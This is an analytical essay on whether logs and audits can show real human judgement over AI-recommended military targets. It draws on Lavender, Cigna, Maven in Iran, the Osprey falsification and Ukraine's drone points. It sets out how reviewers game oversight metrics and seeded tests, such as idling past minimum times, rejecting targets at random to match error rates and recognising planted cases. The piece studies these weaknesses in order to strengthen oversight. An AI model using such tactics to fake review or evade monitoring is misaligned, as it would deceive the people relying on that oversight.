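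The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, had to work that out. His team reviewed the data and intelligence available to the strike team, as well as its communications, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). It also interviewed 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports his conclusion that the causes were "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". One error was failing to notice a child just before the strike.

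Confirmation bias happens in people's minds, so Said had to infer it from what they had seen, said and done. His inference may well be right, but the full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how he reached it. Although the target was wrong, he found no violation of the law of war, which judges attackers by what they could reasonably have known at the time. So even a proven mistake about the target does not settle whether the people involved exercised proper judgement.

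*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends this kind of case review alongside numbers such as rejection rates and review times. But interviews can be inaccurate. Hildreth recalls that one *Vincennes* operator pressed the wrong button 23 times and reported pressing the right one a few times. A log is better evidence of which button an operator pressed, though the operator's own account may be the best evidence investigators have of what he was thinking.

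Auditors also can't reliably infer judgement from results. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 30 are wrong. If a commander approves them all without looking, 97% of the approved targets will be correct. If a careful commander rejects 20 of the wrong targets and mistakenly rejects 20 good ones, 950 of the 960 approved targets will be correct, or about 99%. In 200 attacks, the first commander would make about six mistakes on average and the second about two. Chance could easily hide that difference, and armed forces rarely find out whether the target was correct in each of 200 attacks.

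The body count was easier to check in principle than a commander's judgement, because it referred to physical bodies, whereas judgement leaves no physical trace. Someone willing to take the risk could have walked out and counted the bodies, and neighbours could sometimes have said which of the dead were farmers. The explosion of a Scud warhead was also a physical event that could in principle be checked.

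Automated logs therefore only partly solve the problem of records that cannot be checked against what happened. If the sensors and clocks are sound, the time and place of a launch are largely verifiable. The identity of the people an attack killed is still hard to verify, much as it was in Vietnam, although video will settle some cases. Human judgement is even harder to verify than the body count was. Seeded tests can measure how attentive a reviewer usually is, but not whether he was paying attention during a particular attack.

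The Army's scoring of Patriot engagements had forced almost every case into a success or a failure, so Hildreth suggested adding "probable miss" and "unknown". A human-control metric could also have an "unknown" category. It could report how many approvals the equipment logged, how many targets someone later confirmed, and how many of the decisions an investigator examined. Approvals that no investigator had examined would count as "unknown" on the question of judgement, and for most forces that would be nearly all approvals.

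## Approvals that are logged but involve no judgement

Most ways of gaming a log leave evidence that an auditor can find. A false time conflicts with another clock, and an unrecorded attack leaves a missile unaccounted for in the depot's inventory. Nominal review is the main objection to relying on logs because it leaves no such evidence. The approval did happen, and the log records it accurately.

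### A 20-second check in Gaza

In *‘Lavender’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described reviews of this kind, drawing on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had worked with AI that generated targets. They said that a program called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked some 37,000 people as possible targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt its lists without looking at the intelligence behind them.

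The officers said the only remaining check on a suspected junior militant's identity was to make sure he was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Listening to a voice could be enough. One officer, identified only as B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and contributed only "a stamp of approval". The strike still needed a separate examination of the expected harm to civilians.

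The Israeli military rejects this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had cleared for attack. It also said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Months earlier, it had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

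Both sides could be right about the directives, since officers can skip an examination that the rules require. The evidence of what officers actually did is testimony. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) contains much of the same material, but Abraham had shared the six accounts with the newspaper, so it does not independently confirm them. The 20 seconds is one unnamed officer's estimate of his own habits. A log of review times would be better evidence, whether or not it supported his estimate.

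If B. is right, a log of his work would still look good on several metrics. Every target would have a named approver who had opened the relevant material, and the override rate would be above zero because he would have rejected the women. But his check could not catch what he called the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and his check would have approved every man among them.

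Some officers defended the practice. One said that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant, and B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Checking the sample by hand did involve human judgement, which counts as some control on a broad view such as Ekelhof's, but the judgement was about the program rather than any particular man on the list. The 90% figure may also have stopped being accurate when officers lowered the score needed for an attack, as B. said they did on days when they ran short of targets.

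### What Cigna's scorecards exposed

The evidence from the American health insurer Cigna is stronger because the company kept count of its doctors' decisions. The news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records and reported on them in 2023.

In many American states, a doctor has to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PXDX system checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which the company would pay for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the system sent the claim to a company doctor, who could reject it without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims.

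Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. But former Cigna doctors confirmed the rapid rejections, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

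The case against Cigna rests on the number of rejections as well as the 1.2 seconds. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months. If she worked 320 hours in that time and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds on average for each. An auditor can calculate this upper limit from just the number of decisions and the reviewer's working hours, and the reviewer cannot raise it by leaving a file open on her screen.

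Cigna's records were also revealing because nobody had a reason to make the reviews look longer. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases, so short times looked good. If a regulator had graded the doctors on spending at least a minute per claim, they would have had a reason to open claims in batches and leave them open until the minute had passed. A log kept for another purpose can therefore expose a practice that people would disguise if they knew an inspector was reading it.

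Patients could appeal, so outsiders could test some of the decisions. One man, himself a physician, kept appealing over a $350 blood test until an outside doctor found it medically necessary and Cigna paid. But Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX rejection. A mistaken air strike may be even harder to challenge, because the person with the best evidence of the mistake may be dead.

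### What is known about review times in the Iran war

The American war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That fits a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate, cited by Al-Monitor (2026), of 300 to 500 targets a day once the campaign had settled into a steady pace. The forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets.

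Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI had turned processes that took hours or days into seconds. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, also quotes him as saying that a human always makes the final decision. Neither statement specifies how long that human takes. People outside the chain of command have claimed that humans barely reviewed the targets. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that some experts see human oversight becoming a rubber stamp, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that former officials think the humans behind the systems may be unable to keep up. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

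The strike rate alone doesn't show whether officers used judgement when they approved targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but officers can review different targets at the same time. If 100 officers each worked ten hours that day, they had an hour for each target. Ten officers would have had six minutes. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war began. To estimate the review time, an auditor would need to know how many people reviewed targets and when they started.

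According to an opinion column in Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did it in two weeks in the Iran war. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target took about ten minutes. However, Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he was talking about preparing targets, not checking them before an attack.

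The war's best-known error shows why time is only part of the problem. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, give the Iranian authorities' count of 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. They cite a Military Times investigation that blamed old data in Maven, which still classified the site as a military compound. But Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear. It describes a preliminary US Central Command assessment that American maps did not show the site's conversion to a school, and that the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. It also notes that officials told The New York Times the likely cause was human error, not new technology.

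The strike and the outdated maps are therefore much better established than AI's role. An officer could have studied the outdated maps for an hour and still approved the attack. A check against a source that did not share the maps' mistake, such as recent satellite pictures, might have saved the school.

### Two hundred targets in ten hours

In a hypothetical case, an officer works a 600-minute shift and software sends her 200 recommended targets, 20 of which are wrong. A proper check takes eight minutes, because she has to compare the video with recent images, find out who uses the building and read the intelligence behind the recommendation. She can properly check at most 75 targets. Checking all 200 would take 1,600 minutes, so the shift needs three reviewers.

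Her headquarters instead requires every review to last at least 60 seconds. She can open a file, answer her messages for a minute and press "approve". After 200 minutes, the log contains 200 compliant reviews, and she has two-thirds of her shift left. A three-minute rule would fill the shift exactly, but it would not make her read anything. An eight-minute rule would expose the shortage of reviewers, unless the software let her keep eight files open at once and counted the time for each.

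If a proper check catches 80% of wrong targets and never rejects a correct one, her choices have these average results:

| What she does | Targets approved | Wrong targets among them |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all 200 without looking | 200 | 20 |
| Checks 75 at random and approves the other 125 without looking | 194 | 14 |
| Checks 75 at random and sends the other 125 back | 69 | 1.5 |

The third choice is by far the safest, but it cuts the number of approved targets by about two-thirds, and her commander may not accept that. A conscientious person might make the second choice under pressure, but it still lets through 14 of the 20 errors.

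*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an approver without enough time for the decision should not count as oversight. Under that rule, the force could claim human review for at most 75 of the 200 targets, or 37.5%, regardless of how many approvals were logged. This cap is harder to game than a minimum time because it depends on staff hours, which a force can check against its rosters. A headquarters could still list reviewers who were doing other work, or insist that a proper check takes only three minutes.

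How long a proper check takes depends on the question. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of Time Limitations on Target Identification*, tested 36 expert image analysts in two experiments and found that limiting them to four seconds per image did not impair their performance. So a short review does not prove that the reviewer failed to look. But those analysts only had to identify a target in a picture. However skilled they were, they could not have told in four seconds that a former barracks is now a school if the picture did not show it. A force would have to measure how long each kind of check takes, preferably with reviewers who gain nothing from a low figure.

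### How a reviewer can look diligent

Counting the pages that the officer opened would be little better than timing her. If she had to open the video, the map and the file on civilian risk for each target, 600 clicks would satisfy the auditor for the whole shift, even if she studied none of them. The count would expose a reviewer who never opened the map, but only until she learned that somebody was counting.

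The override rate seems harder to fake, because it can be checked against the software's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the two, on the grounds that a person who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing it. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a random batch of 50 has only about a 0.5% chance of containing no errors, so 50 approvals in a row should make an auditor suspicious.

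An officer who knows the benchmark can reject 20 of the 200 targets at random, which makes her override rate exactly 10%. On average, though, she rejects only two of the 20 wrong targets and approves the other 18. She might do somewhat better by rejecting the 20 with the lowest confidence scores, but then she is only repeating the software's own assessment.

An auditor can detect an officer who rejects targets at random by having a second team re-examine the rejected ones. If 20 of 200 targets are wrong, only about 10% of the random rejections would be right. An officer with enough time to judge each target might reject 16 of the 20 wrong ones and mistakenly reject nine of the 180 correct ones, so 64% of her rejections would be right. The comparison works only if the second team can identify wrong targets more accurately than the officer.

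Some experimental evidence supports having operators write down their judgement before they see the software's recommendation. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this type make people less likely to rely on AI when they shouldn't. But if the queue contains only targets that the software has recommended, and 180 of 200 are military, an operator can write "military" every time and be right in 90% of cases. Adding 200 ordinary buildings that the software had not flagged would lower her accuracy to 180 out of 400, or 45%, but it would also double the number of cases she has to judge.

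### Planting errors to see who finds them

All these metrics record what a reviewer does, while a seeded test measures whether she finds mistakes. An examiner places a case with a known right answer among the real ones, without telling her, and checks whether she gets it right.

Airports already do this with a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real bag, and afterwards displays a message that the threat was a test. The tests give the airport a score for each screener and give the screeners something to find.

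Laboratory research suggests that the second benefit matters. Fleck and Mitroff found that when targets rarely appear, people searching images answer faster and miss many more of them. Often they had noticed the target but responded too quickly, and they missed far fewer when they could correct their answers. The study does not test threat image projection, so it supports the method only indirectly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites similar findings on automation by Parasuraman and Manzey, in which experts became less vigilant when a machine was reliably right and recovered when its reliability varied.

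More accurate targeting software could therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, an officer who reviewed 200 a shift would see a real error about once every five shifts. Planting errors among the recommendations would give her a reason to keep checking them.

Planted errors would separate a careful reviewer from a nominal one quite quickly. Suppose both have enough time for their work, and an examiner plants 20 errors among each reviewer's cases over several weeks. On average, the careful reviewer catches 80% of them, or 16, and the nominal one catches 5%, or one. If the pass mark is ten, the careful reviewer would fail less than once in 1,000 tests, and the nominal one would almost never pass. This calculation assumes that each catch is independent of the others.

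| Test | Chance that a reviewer who catches 80% fails | Chance that a weaker reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 planted errors, pass mark 10 | Under 0.1% | Almost zero, if she catches 5% |
| 5 planted errors, pass mark 3 | 6% | 0.1%, if she catches 5% |
| 20 planted errors, pass mark 14 | 9% | 25%, if she catches 60% |

Five planted errors are enough to expose someone who isn't looking. Distinguishing a good reviewer from a mediocre one takes many more.

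A heavy workload can lower the score. If the examiner puts all 20 planted errors into the officer's 200-target shift, she has 220 cases and still has time to check only 75. If she picks those 75 at random and approves the rest without looking, she will catch about 27% of the planted errors, even if she catches 80% of those she examines. The low score is correct, but the headquarters that gave her 220 cases is more to blame than she is.

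Regulators of civilian AI are also deciding whether to test reviewers or only check that they exist. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to enforce this. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. An experiment can test whether overseers notice bad outputs and correct them. Checklists are cheap, but a firm can pass even if its oversight doesn't work. Experiments need expert staff, and their results may not hold in another setting or after a change of software or personnel.

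The Act's rule for certain biometric identifications shows the difference. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If they err independently, two people who each catch 80% of false matches together catch 96%, while two who each catch 5% together catch less than 10%. A checklist would record two confirmations in both cases.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. They also cite research in which human overseers missed bad outputs or added errors and biases of their own. The examiner must therefore count how many correct targets each reviewer rejects, as well as how many planted errors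 they catch. An officer who rejects every target catches all 20 planted errors, and one who rejects half at random catches about ten, which would meet the first pass mark in the table more often than not.

### How the test can go wrong

The simplest way to beat a seeded test is to recognise it. A planted target may have no aircraft assigned to strike it, or its video may show summer leaves in January. Officers who spot a planted target will tell the next shift. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly, because anyone who learns them can prepare for them. Producing fresh, realistic cases every week would take an examiner a lot of work.

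If the unit writes its own tests, it can make them easy, for example by using a hospital with a red cross on the roof as the planted target. It can also put its best reviewer on duty when it expects a test. An inspector general could choose the cases and the dates, but would need help from people who know the current targets, and they might warn their colleagues.

A reviewer might also pass the test by using a second AI program to check the first one's recommendations for mistakes. That could save lives, and a force might be right to adopt it. But the score would then measure the second program's performance, while the log would still record the judgement as hers.

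Even an honest test can overstate how well an officer catches the software's real errors. An examiner may plant obvious mistakes, such as a bus labelled as a tank, while the software's own mistakes are convincing because they come from the same outdated map that the officer uses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a ratio that would reveal this: the share of the software's own errors that the officer misses, divided by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. If the ratio is 1, the software's errors are no harder for her to catch than the planted ones. If she misses 20% of the planted errors but 60% of the software's, the ratio is 3, and she scores 80% on the test while missing 12 of 20 real errors. Somebody has to confirm a good number of real errors before the ratio can be calculated, and armed forces can seldom do that.

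The greatest danger comes from running such tests in live operations. An airport screener who misses a projected image of a bomb lets a harmless bag through, but an officer who misses a planted error has approved an attack on a real place, which the examiner knows is a mistake. Something must then stop the attack before a weapon is released.

Planted targets can get past the safeguards meant to remove them. Suppose 50 officers each receive 20 planted targets a day, and software fails to remove one in 10,000 of those they approve. If careful officers wrongly approved about 200 a day in total, a false target would get through about once every 50 days. If nominal reviewers approved 950, that would happen about every ten or eleven days. The test is therefore most dangerous in units with nominal reviewers, which need it most. Someone could also copy a planted target into another list without the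 label that marks it as a test. The Minab strike suggests that a wrong entry can stay in a military database for years.

Tests that plant errors in a target list can also make people dismiss real warnings. If an officer reports that a school is on the list, her commander may assume she has found that day's planted error and leave the school on the list.

An examiner can avoid these risks by replaying old cases, with known outcomes, on equipment that has no connection to any weapon. The officer would then know she was being tested, so the result would show how well she can review, not how well she usually does. For planned attacks on buildings, an examiner could plant errors hours before anyone assigns a weapon and remove them before that stage, but this would not work for a rocket launcher that is about to move. The delay would also give officers a chance to correct hasty answers, which helped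 in Fleck and Mitroff's experiments.

A second team could instead re-examine a random sample of real approvals without knowing what the first officer had decided. If the first officer approved everything, the team would have to re-examine about 200 targets to encounter 20 errors, which would take nearly 27 hours at eight minutes each. Its answers would also be judgements, not known facts. But this method avoids putting false targets into the system, and the team could stop a real mistake if it worked before the attack.

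## How careers and command pressure act on a logged system

An officer with 200 targets in her queue cannot hire more reviewers. Her superiors decide how many people share the reviewing, how fast they must work and whose results count towards promotion. Through these decisions, they can change what the log records without editing it, and sometimes without giving an order.

### A squadron whose aircraft had to look ready

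In 2000 the US Marine Corps was introducing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Two crashes that year killed 23 Marines. After the second, on 11 December, the Pentagon suspended Osprey flights and began a review that could have ended the $40 billion programme. According to Time magazine, the Marines wanted 75% of the aircraft to be ready to fly at any time. Mechanics in their only Osprey squadron, at New River in North Carolina, recorded which aircraft were ready.

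In January 2001 the navy secretary's office received an audio tape and an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to be an Osprey mechanic. The writer alleged that the squadron was reporting aircraft as fully ready for missions when they could not fly. On the tape, the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Odin Fred Leberman, told his Marines that they needed to "lie or manipulate the data" because "this program is in jeopardy", according to CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey*. A senior Marine official told reporters that Leberman had admitted to essentially what was on the tape, according to the Associated Press' *Officer Admits Osprey Falsifying* (2001).

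The Pentagon's inspector general took over the case. His office conducted 700 interviews and examined 3,000 maintenance documents and more than 219,000 e-mails. According to the Associated Press' *INVESTIGATION finds Osprey commander falsified aircraft records* (2001), he concluded that the squadron had falsified its records because Leberman perceived pressure from his superiors, but found no evidence that any of them had directed or even suggested it.

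Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, the head of Marine aviation, had already denied that Leberman was pushed to show better rates. He told a reporter that many people "perceive pressure on the highway of life", according to the transcript of the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2001). But after a critical test report in November, another general, James Amos, had said that the Marines wanted a reliable aircraft and were "driving the program office to make that happen". Time took this as a sign that the pressure on Leberman was real. McCorkle may have been right that nobody asked for false figures, but a commander whose aircraft faced cancellation could still work out which figures his generals hoped to see.

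The inspector general dated the falsification from 20 December to 11 January, when the Ospreys were grounded, so no failed take-off could expose a false entry. The letter alleged more than two years of deception, and there was one sign of earlier trouble. Amos had announced that an average of 73.2% of the aircraft were available in early November, but CBS News' *Osprey Officer Backs Out* reports that handwritten logs for the same period showed that only 38% could fly. The falsification that the inspector general identified began too late to explain that gap.

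The Osprey carried automatic recorders, and investigators of the December crash used their data on vibration and engine performance. But a mechanic, not a sensor, decided whether an aircraft counted as ready, and his commander had told him what the answer should be.

AIN's *Officers found liable in Marine Osprey inquiry* reports the outcomes for the eight men the Marine Corps charged. Leberman received a letter of reprimand for dereliction of duty and conduct unbecoming an officer. A colonel above him received one for dereliction alone, because he should have known. A captain was found to have neglected his duty but went unpunished, and the other five, including the only general, were cleared. Twelve years later, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *MV-22 Squadrons Could Improve Reporting of Mission Capability Rates and Readiness* (2013) reported that Osprey readiness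 rates were again unreliable, because commanders in five of six squadrons had calculated them from erroneous inventory reports and work orders.

### Two hundred and ninety-seven days of training in 256

Leberman's squadron had a programme to save, but US Army officers also gave false figures about much more routine matters. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, argue that the Army made this almost unavoidable by requiring more than its units could do. An earlier War College study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days, so even a company that did nothing else could have completed only about 86% of it. In 2012 Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies had completed all their mandatory training and paperwork before deployment.

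Wong and Gerras, both retired officers who taught or did research at the Army War College, talked with scores of officers, from captains at training bases to former brigade commanders. The officers tended to begin with firm denials. After about 20 minutes, they would start to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then give examples. The sample was not random, so it cannot show how common false reporting was. But the officers' accounts of how it worked carry some weight because they were describing their own misconduct.

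One captain said his soldiers had to take online courses when they returned from pre-deployment leave, but there weren't enough computers. Each nine-man squad picked its smartest member to take the course nine times and collect a certificate for everyone. A log on the training server could have accurately recorded that all nine sessions took place while attributing eight of them to the wrong soldiers. An engagement log has the same weakness if a deputy uses the commander's credentials.

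The people who received the figures often knew they were wrong. An officer on the Army staff told Wong and Gerras that "nobody believes the data". Commanders still had a reason to inflate the figures, because their rivals did. One officer said that a company commander who truthfully reports 85% looks like a bad leader if every other commander reports full compliance. Another compared his colleagues to vultures waiting for somebody to tell the truth. The same would happen with a human-control metric if promotion boards compared battalions. A battalion that honestly reported 85% would look negligent beside neighbours that reported 100%, even if all of them had the same shortage of reviewers.

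Removing a metric from promotion files would not stop all false reporting, since ambition is not the only motive. One captain in a combat zone falsified a report of how far a lieutenant had been standing from a bomb, because an accurate figure might have led to the lieutenant's evacuation and left his men without a leader.

Some of Wong and Gerras's findings favour machine logs. Soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq had to prepare a set of slides after every contact with the enemy. Some stopped reporting contacts to avoid the work, and one officer began pasting old slides into new reports. Equipment that saves the time, place and video automatically would remove that reason for leaving contacts out. Wong and Gerras also recommend that the Army check minor requirements by sampling or auditing instead of requiring an officer's signature, and that senior leaders cut the number of requirements. Audits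 without those cuts would have caught more false reports, but the companies would still have been 41 days short.

### Paying for the task that can be measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a general analysis of jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same time, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. The employer may then be worse off than with a weak reward or none at all.

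Suppose an officer has ten hours to divide between completing engagement records and checking targets. She has to spend at least four hours on the records, which completes 80% of them, and each further hour adds 5 percentage points. Each hour of checking catches two wrong targets. If each catch gives her 3 units of satisfaction, an hour of checking gives her 6.

Suppose an officer divides her time between checking targets and completing records, and her headquarters now rewards complete records. An hour on the records makes them 5 percentage points more complete. If each point is worth 1 unit to her, that hour brings her 5 units, which is less than she gets from an hour of checking targets, so she keeps checking targets. If headquarters doubles the reward, the hour brings her 10 units, which is more than she gets from checking targets, so she switches to the records until they are complete.

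| Reward for each percentage point | Hours on records | Hours checking targets | Records complete | Wrong targets caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4 | 6 | 80% | 12 |
| 2 units | 8 | 2 | 100% | 4 |

The stronger reward raises the metric by 20 points and lets eight more wrong targets through. Every record is accurate, and she works ten hours in both cases.

Holmström and Milgrom's argument suggests that headquarters could either weaken the reward or give the measured task to somebody else. Automatic recording is a version of the second remedy, because it frees the hours she spent on forms. But headquarters may then start rewarding something else the equipment counts, such as approvals per hour, and checking will suffer again. The tasks conflict less when one helps with the other, for example if writing down what she sees makes her notice a mistake.

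### Points for kills on video

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus, also called ePoints, is closer than the Osprey case to a logged system with high stakes. It began as a pilot in August 2024. Drone units earn points for killing or wounding Russian soldiers and for hitting equipment, and they spend the points on drones and other gear in an online government market. Rewards for killing distorted the body count in Vietnam, and this scheme has them too, but units must submit video instead of just reporting their own results.

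Shevko (2025) reports in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* that a crew's attack drone has to film its approach, and a second drone has to film the result, as evidence. The unit uploads the footage to Delta, a military database, and teams from two government bodies check it. Analysts in Kyiv told the BBC that they review thousands of hits a day and classify each as "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different amounts.

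Officials change the point values often. The July and August figures below come from the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) covers most of the later changes.

| Date | Reported values and changes |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Up to 50 points for a rocket launcher, 40 for a destroyed tank, 20 for a damaged one, and 6 for a dead soldier (previously 2); a prisoner earns ten times as much as a kill |
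| August 2025 | 8 points for a tank, 25 for a drone pilot |
| September 2025 | Points for Russian infantry doubled |
| April 2026 | A drone operator earns twice as much as an infantryman |
| December 2026 | A jet-powered attack drone earns five times as much as an ordinary one |

The sources are not fully consistent. Shevko quotes an officer who complained in mid-2025 that a skilled drone operator was worth only 3.2 points. By May 2026 the values were classified, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), though the minister in charge, Mykhailo Fedorov, had put the value of an infantryman at 12 points the year before. In July 2025 a tank was worth nearly seven dead infantrymen. If it was still worth 8 points that autumn, it was worth less than one infantryman.

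In a Politico article that Low (2025) reposted, Fedorov said that raising the value of infantry from two points to six had doubled the number killed in a month. He was promoting his own scheme, and a rise in confirmed kills could also mean that crews were filming more of them. It is also uncertain whether the higher reward caused the rise. The head of the agency behind the scheme told The Washington Post that officials had shifted the rewards because Russia was pulling its vehicles back and sending small groups of infantry instead. That change in tactics would have led to more infantry deaths however many points they were worth.

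Soldiers' complaints are more specific, and they match what Holmström and Milgrom's argument would predict. Shevko reports that some crews chased armoured vehicles while infantry advanced dangerously close, before the general staff had the points value of infantry raised. Some units kept intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones away from quiet sectors. A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles already out of action to earn more points. Crews who flew drones 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines often earned nothing because no second drone could film the result.

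Yurii Fedorenko, who commands one of the leading drone units, blames selfish commanders rather than the scheme, and told Shevko that they are a minority. He may be right, but even if the reward works badly only for selfish commanders, it still needs a check on them. His own unit has also done well under the present rules. When he became a Hero of Ukraine in January 2026, the announcement (President of Ukraine, 2026) credited his unit with more than 30,000 targets in about seven months.

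### The brigade that came first

Video did not end inflated claims. In December 2024 one brigade reported more destroyed targets than Ukraine's most famous drone units, and others fighting in the same area didn't believe it. The journalist Yurii Butusov investigated, and his *Destruction rating* reports that the brigade really had been very effective but that its database entries contained errors. Some recorded one soldier's death several times. Others listed two assault groups of four men as killed, although the video did not show it, and an armoured vehicle as destroyed when nothing had hit it.

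The brigade lost 300 points and its place in the ranking. Butusov doesn't say whether the errors were deliberate. The footage that disproved some of the claims was already available, but the checks in Kyiv had weakened that month because the president's office had taken over drone distribution and it was unclear whom the checkers answered to. Neighbouring units noticed the errors because they knew the area and because the brigade's points affected their own supply of drones. Officials then let neighbouring units check each other's claims. Butusov warned that this could also make units compete for targets.

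His account is credible partly because he supports the scheme and says he once proposed such a ranking. Other allegations need more caution. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* describes a video, spread by Russian channels, that posed as Ukrainian journalism and claimed soldiers were submitting old or AI-generated strike footage.

Footage also settles only whether a target was hit or destroyed, which is what earns points. The Washington Post describes one submission in which a Russian soldier threw his hands above his head and began to run as the drone closed in, and a second video showed his body. The newspaper calls this panic and does not suggest that he was surrendering. An investigator might still want to examine the strike, but recording it as "hit" or "destroyed" doesn't show whether the crew should have attacked, or who decided. US Army lawyers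 Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski note in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that published accounts don't make clear whether units have to submit all their footage, so a unit might withhold a questionable strike. It would lose the points for one kill but avoid an inquiry.

Career pressure also affects logged systems. In Ukraine, the reward for a high score goes mainly to the unit, but it may matter more than a promotion because a unit short of drones is in greater danger. Video makes an invented kill much harder to claim than it was in Vietnam, but it has less effect on which targets crews choose and doesn't make a high score less attractive. If an army rewarded units for good human-control scores with more equipment or more freedom to use autonomous weapons, commanders would look for engagements that were easy to document, and some would neglect whatever the score left out.

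### Pressure before the approval

A superior who wanted a higher body count could press a lieutenant to report one. If a machine records the approvals, a superior who wants more of them has to change the conditions under which officers make decisions, before they make them.

Quotas and staffing are the simplest ways for commanders to influence reviewers. A general who demands 200 approved targets a day and assigns one reviewer has largely decided how carefully that reviewer will work, but the log records each approval as the reviewer's. The quota may have been given only in a briefing, and the staffing decision may be recorded only in a personnel file that weapons auditors don't think to request.

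He can also change the categories and thresholds. If the software nominates targets only when its confidence is above 90%, lowering the limit to 80% will produce more nominations, and every review will still look normal. Changing what counts as self-defence, or as a military vehicle, can have a similar effect. Ukrainian officials in Kyiv can redirect hundreds of units by changing one value. They have good reasons to make such changes openly within the forces and to hide the values from Russia, but classifying the values also prevents outsiders from seeing what the state is paying for.

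The most effective pressure may come from who takes the blame for a refusal. Suppose the reviewer refuses to approve a real rocket launcher. There is a 50% chance that somebody notices, because the launcher fires again, and this costs her 1 unit of reputation. If she approves a wrong target, there is only a 5% chance that anybody finds out, but it then costs her 10 units. Let p be the chance that the target is wrong. Her expected costs are

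refusing: (1 − p) × 0.5 × 1

approving: p × 0.05 × 10

These are equal when p is 50%. If she thinks only of her career, she should approve any target that is more likely right than wrong, even though the penalty for a mistaken strike would be ten times the penalty for a mistaken refusal. A log that puts her name on every refusal would increase the pressure to approve in a force that rarely investigates approvals.

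An audit can reverse this incentive. If examiners discovered half of the wrong approvals, the officer's expected penalty for approving a target would be p × 0.5 × 10, where p is the chance that the target is wrong, and she would have reason to refuse any target with more than about a 9% chance of being wrong. The numbers are invented, but they show why the rate at which a force discovers its mistakes can matter more than how severely it punishes them. Audits can also create the opposite problem, because an officer who fears only the audit will refuse targets that her army has good reason to attack.

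### Who watches the log

Critics could argue that live dashboards let a headquarters put more pressure on subordinates. Kinnard's general could threaten brigade commanders only over counts they had already reported. With a live log, a headquarters could see that one reviewer takes nine minutes per target while her colleagues take two, and call her the same morning.

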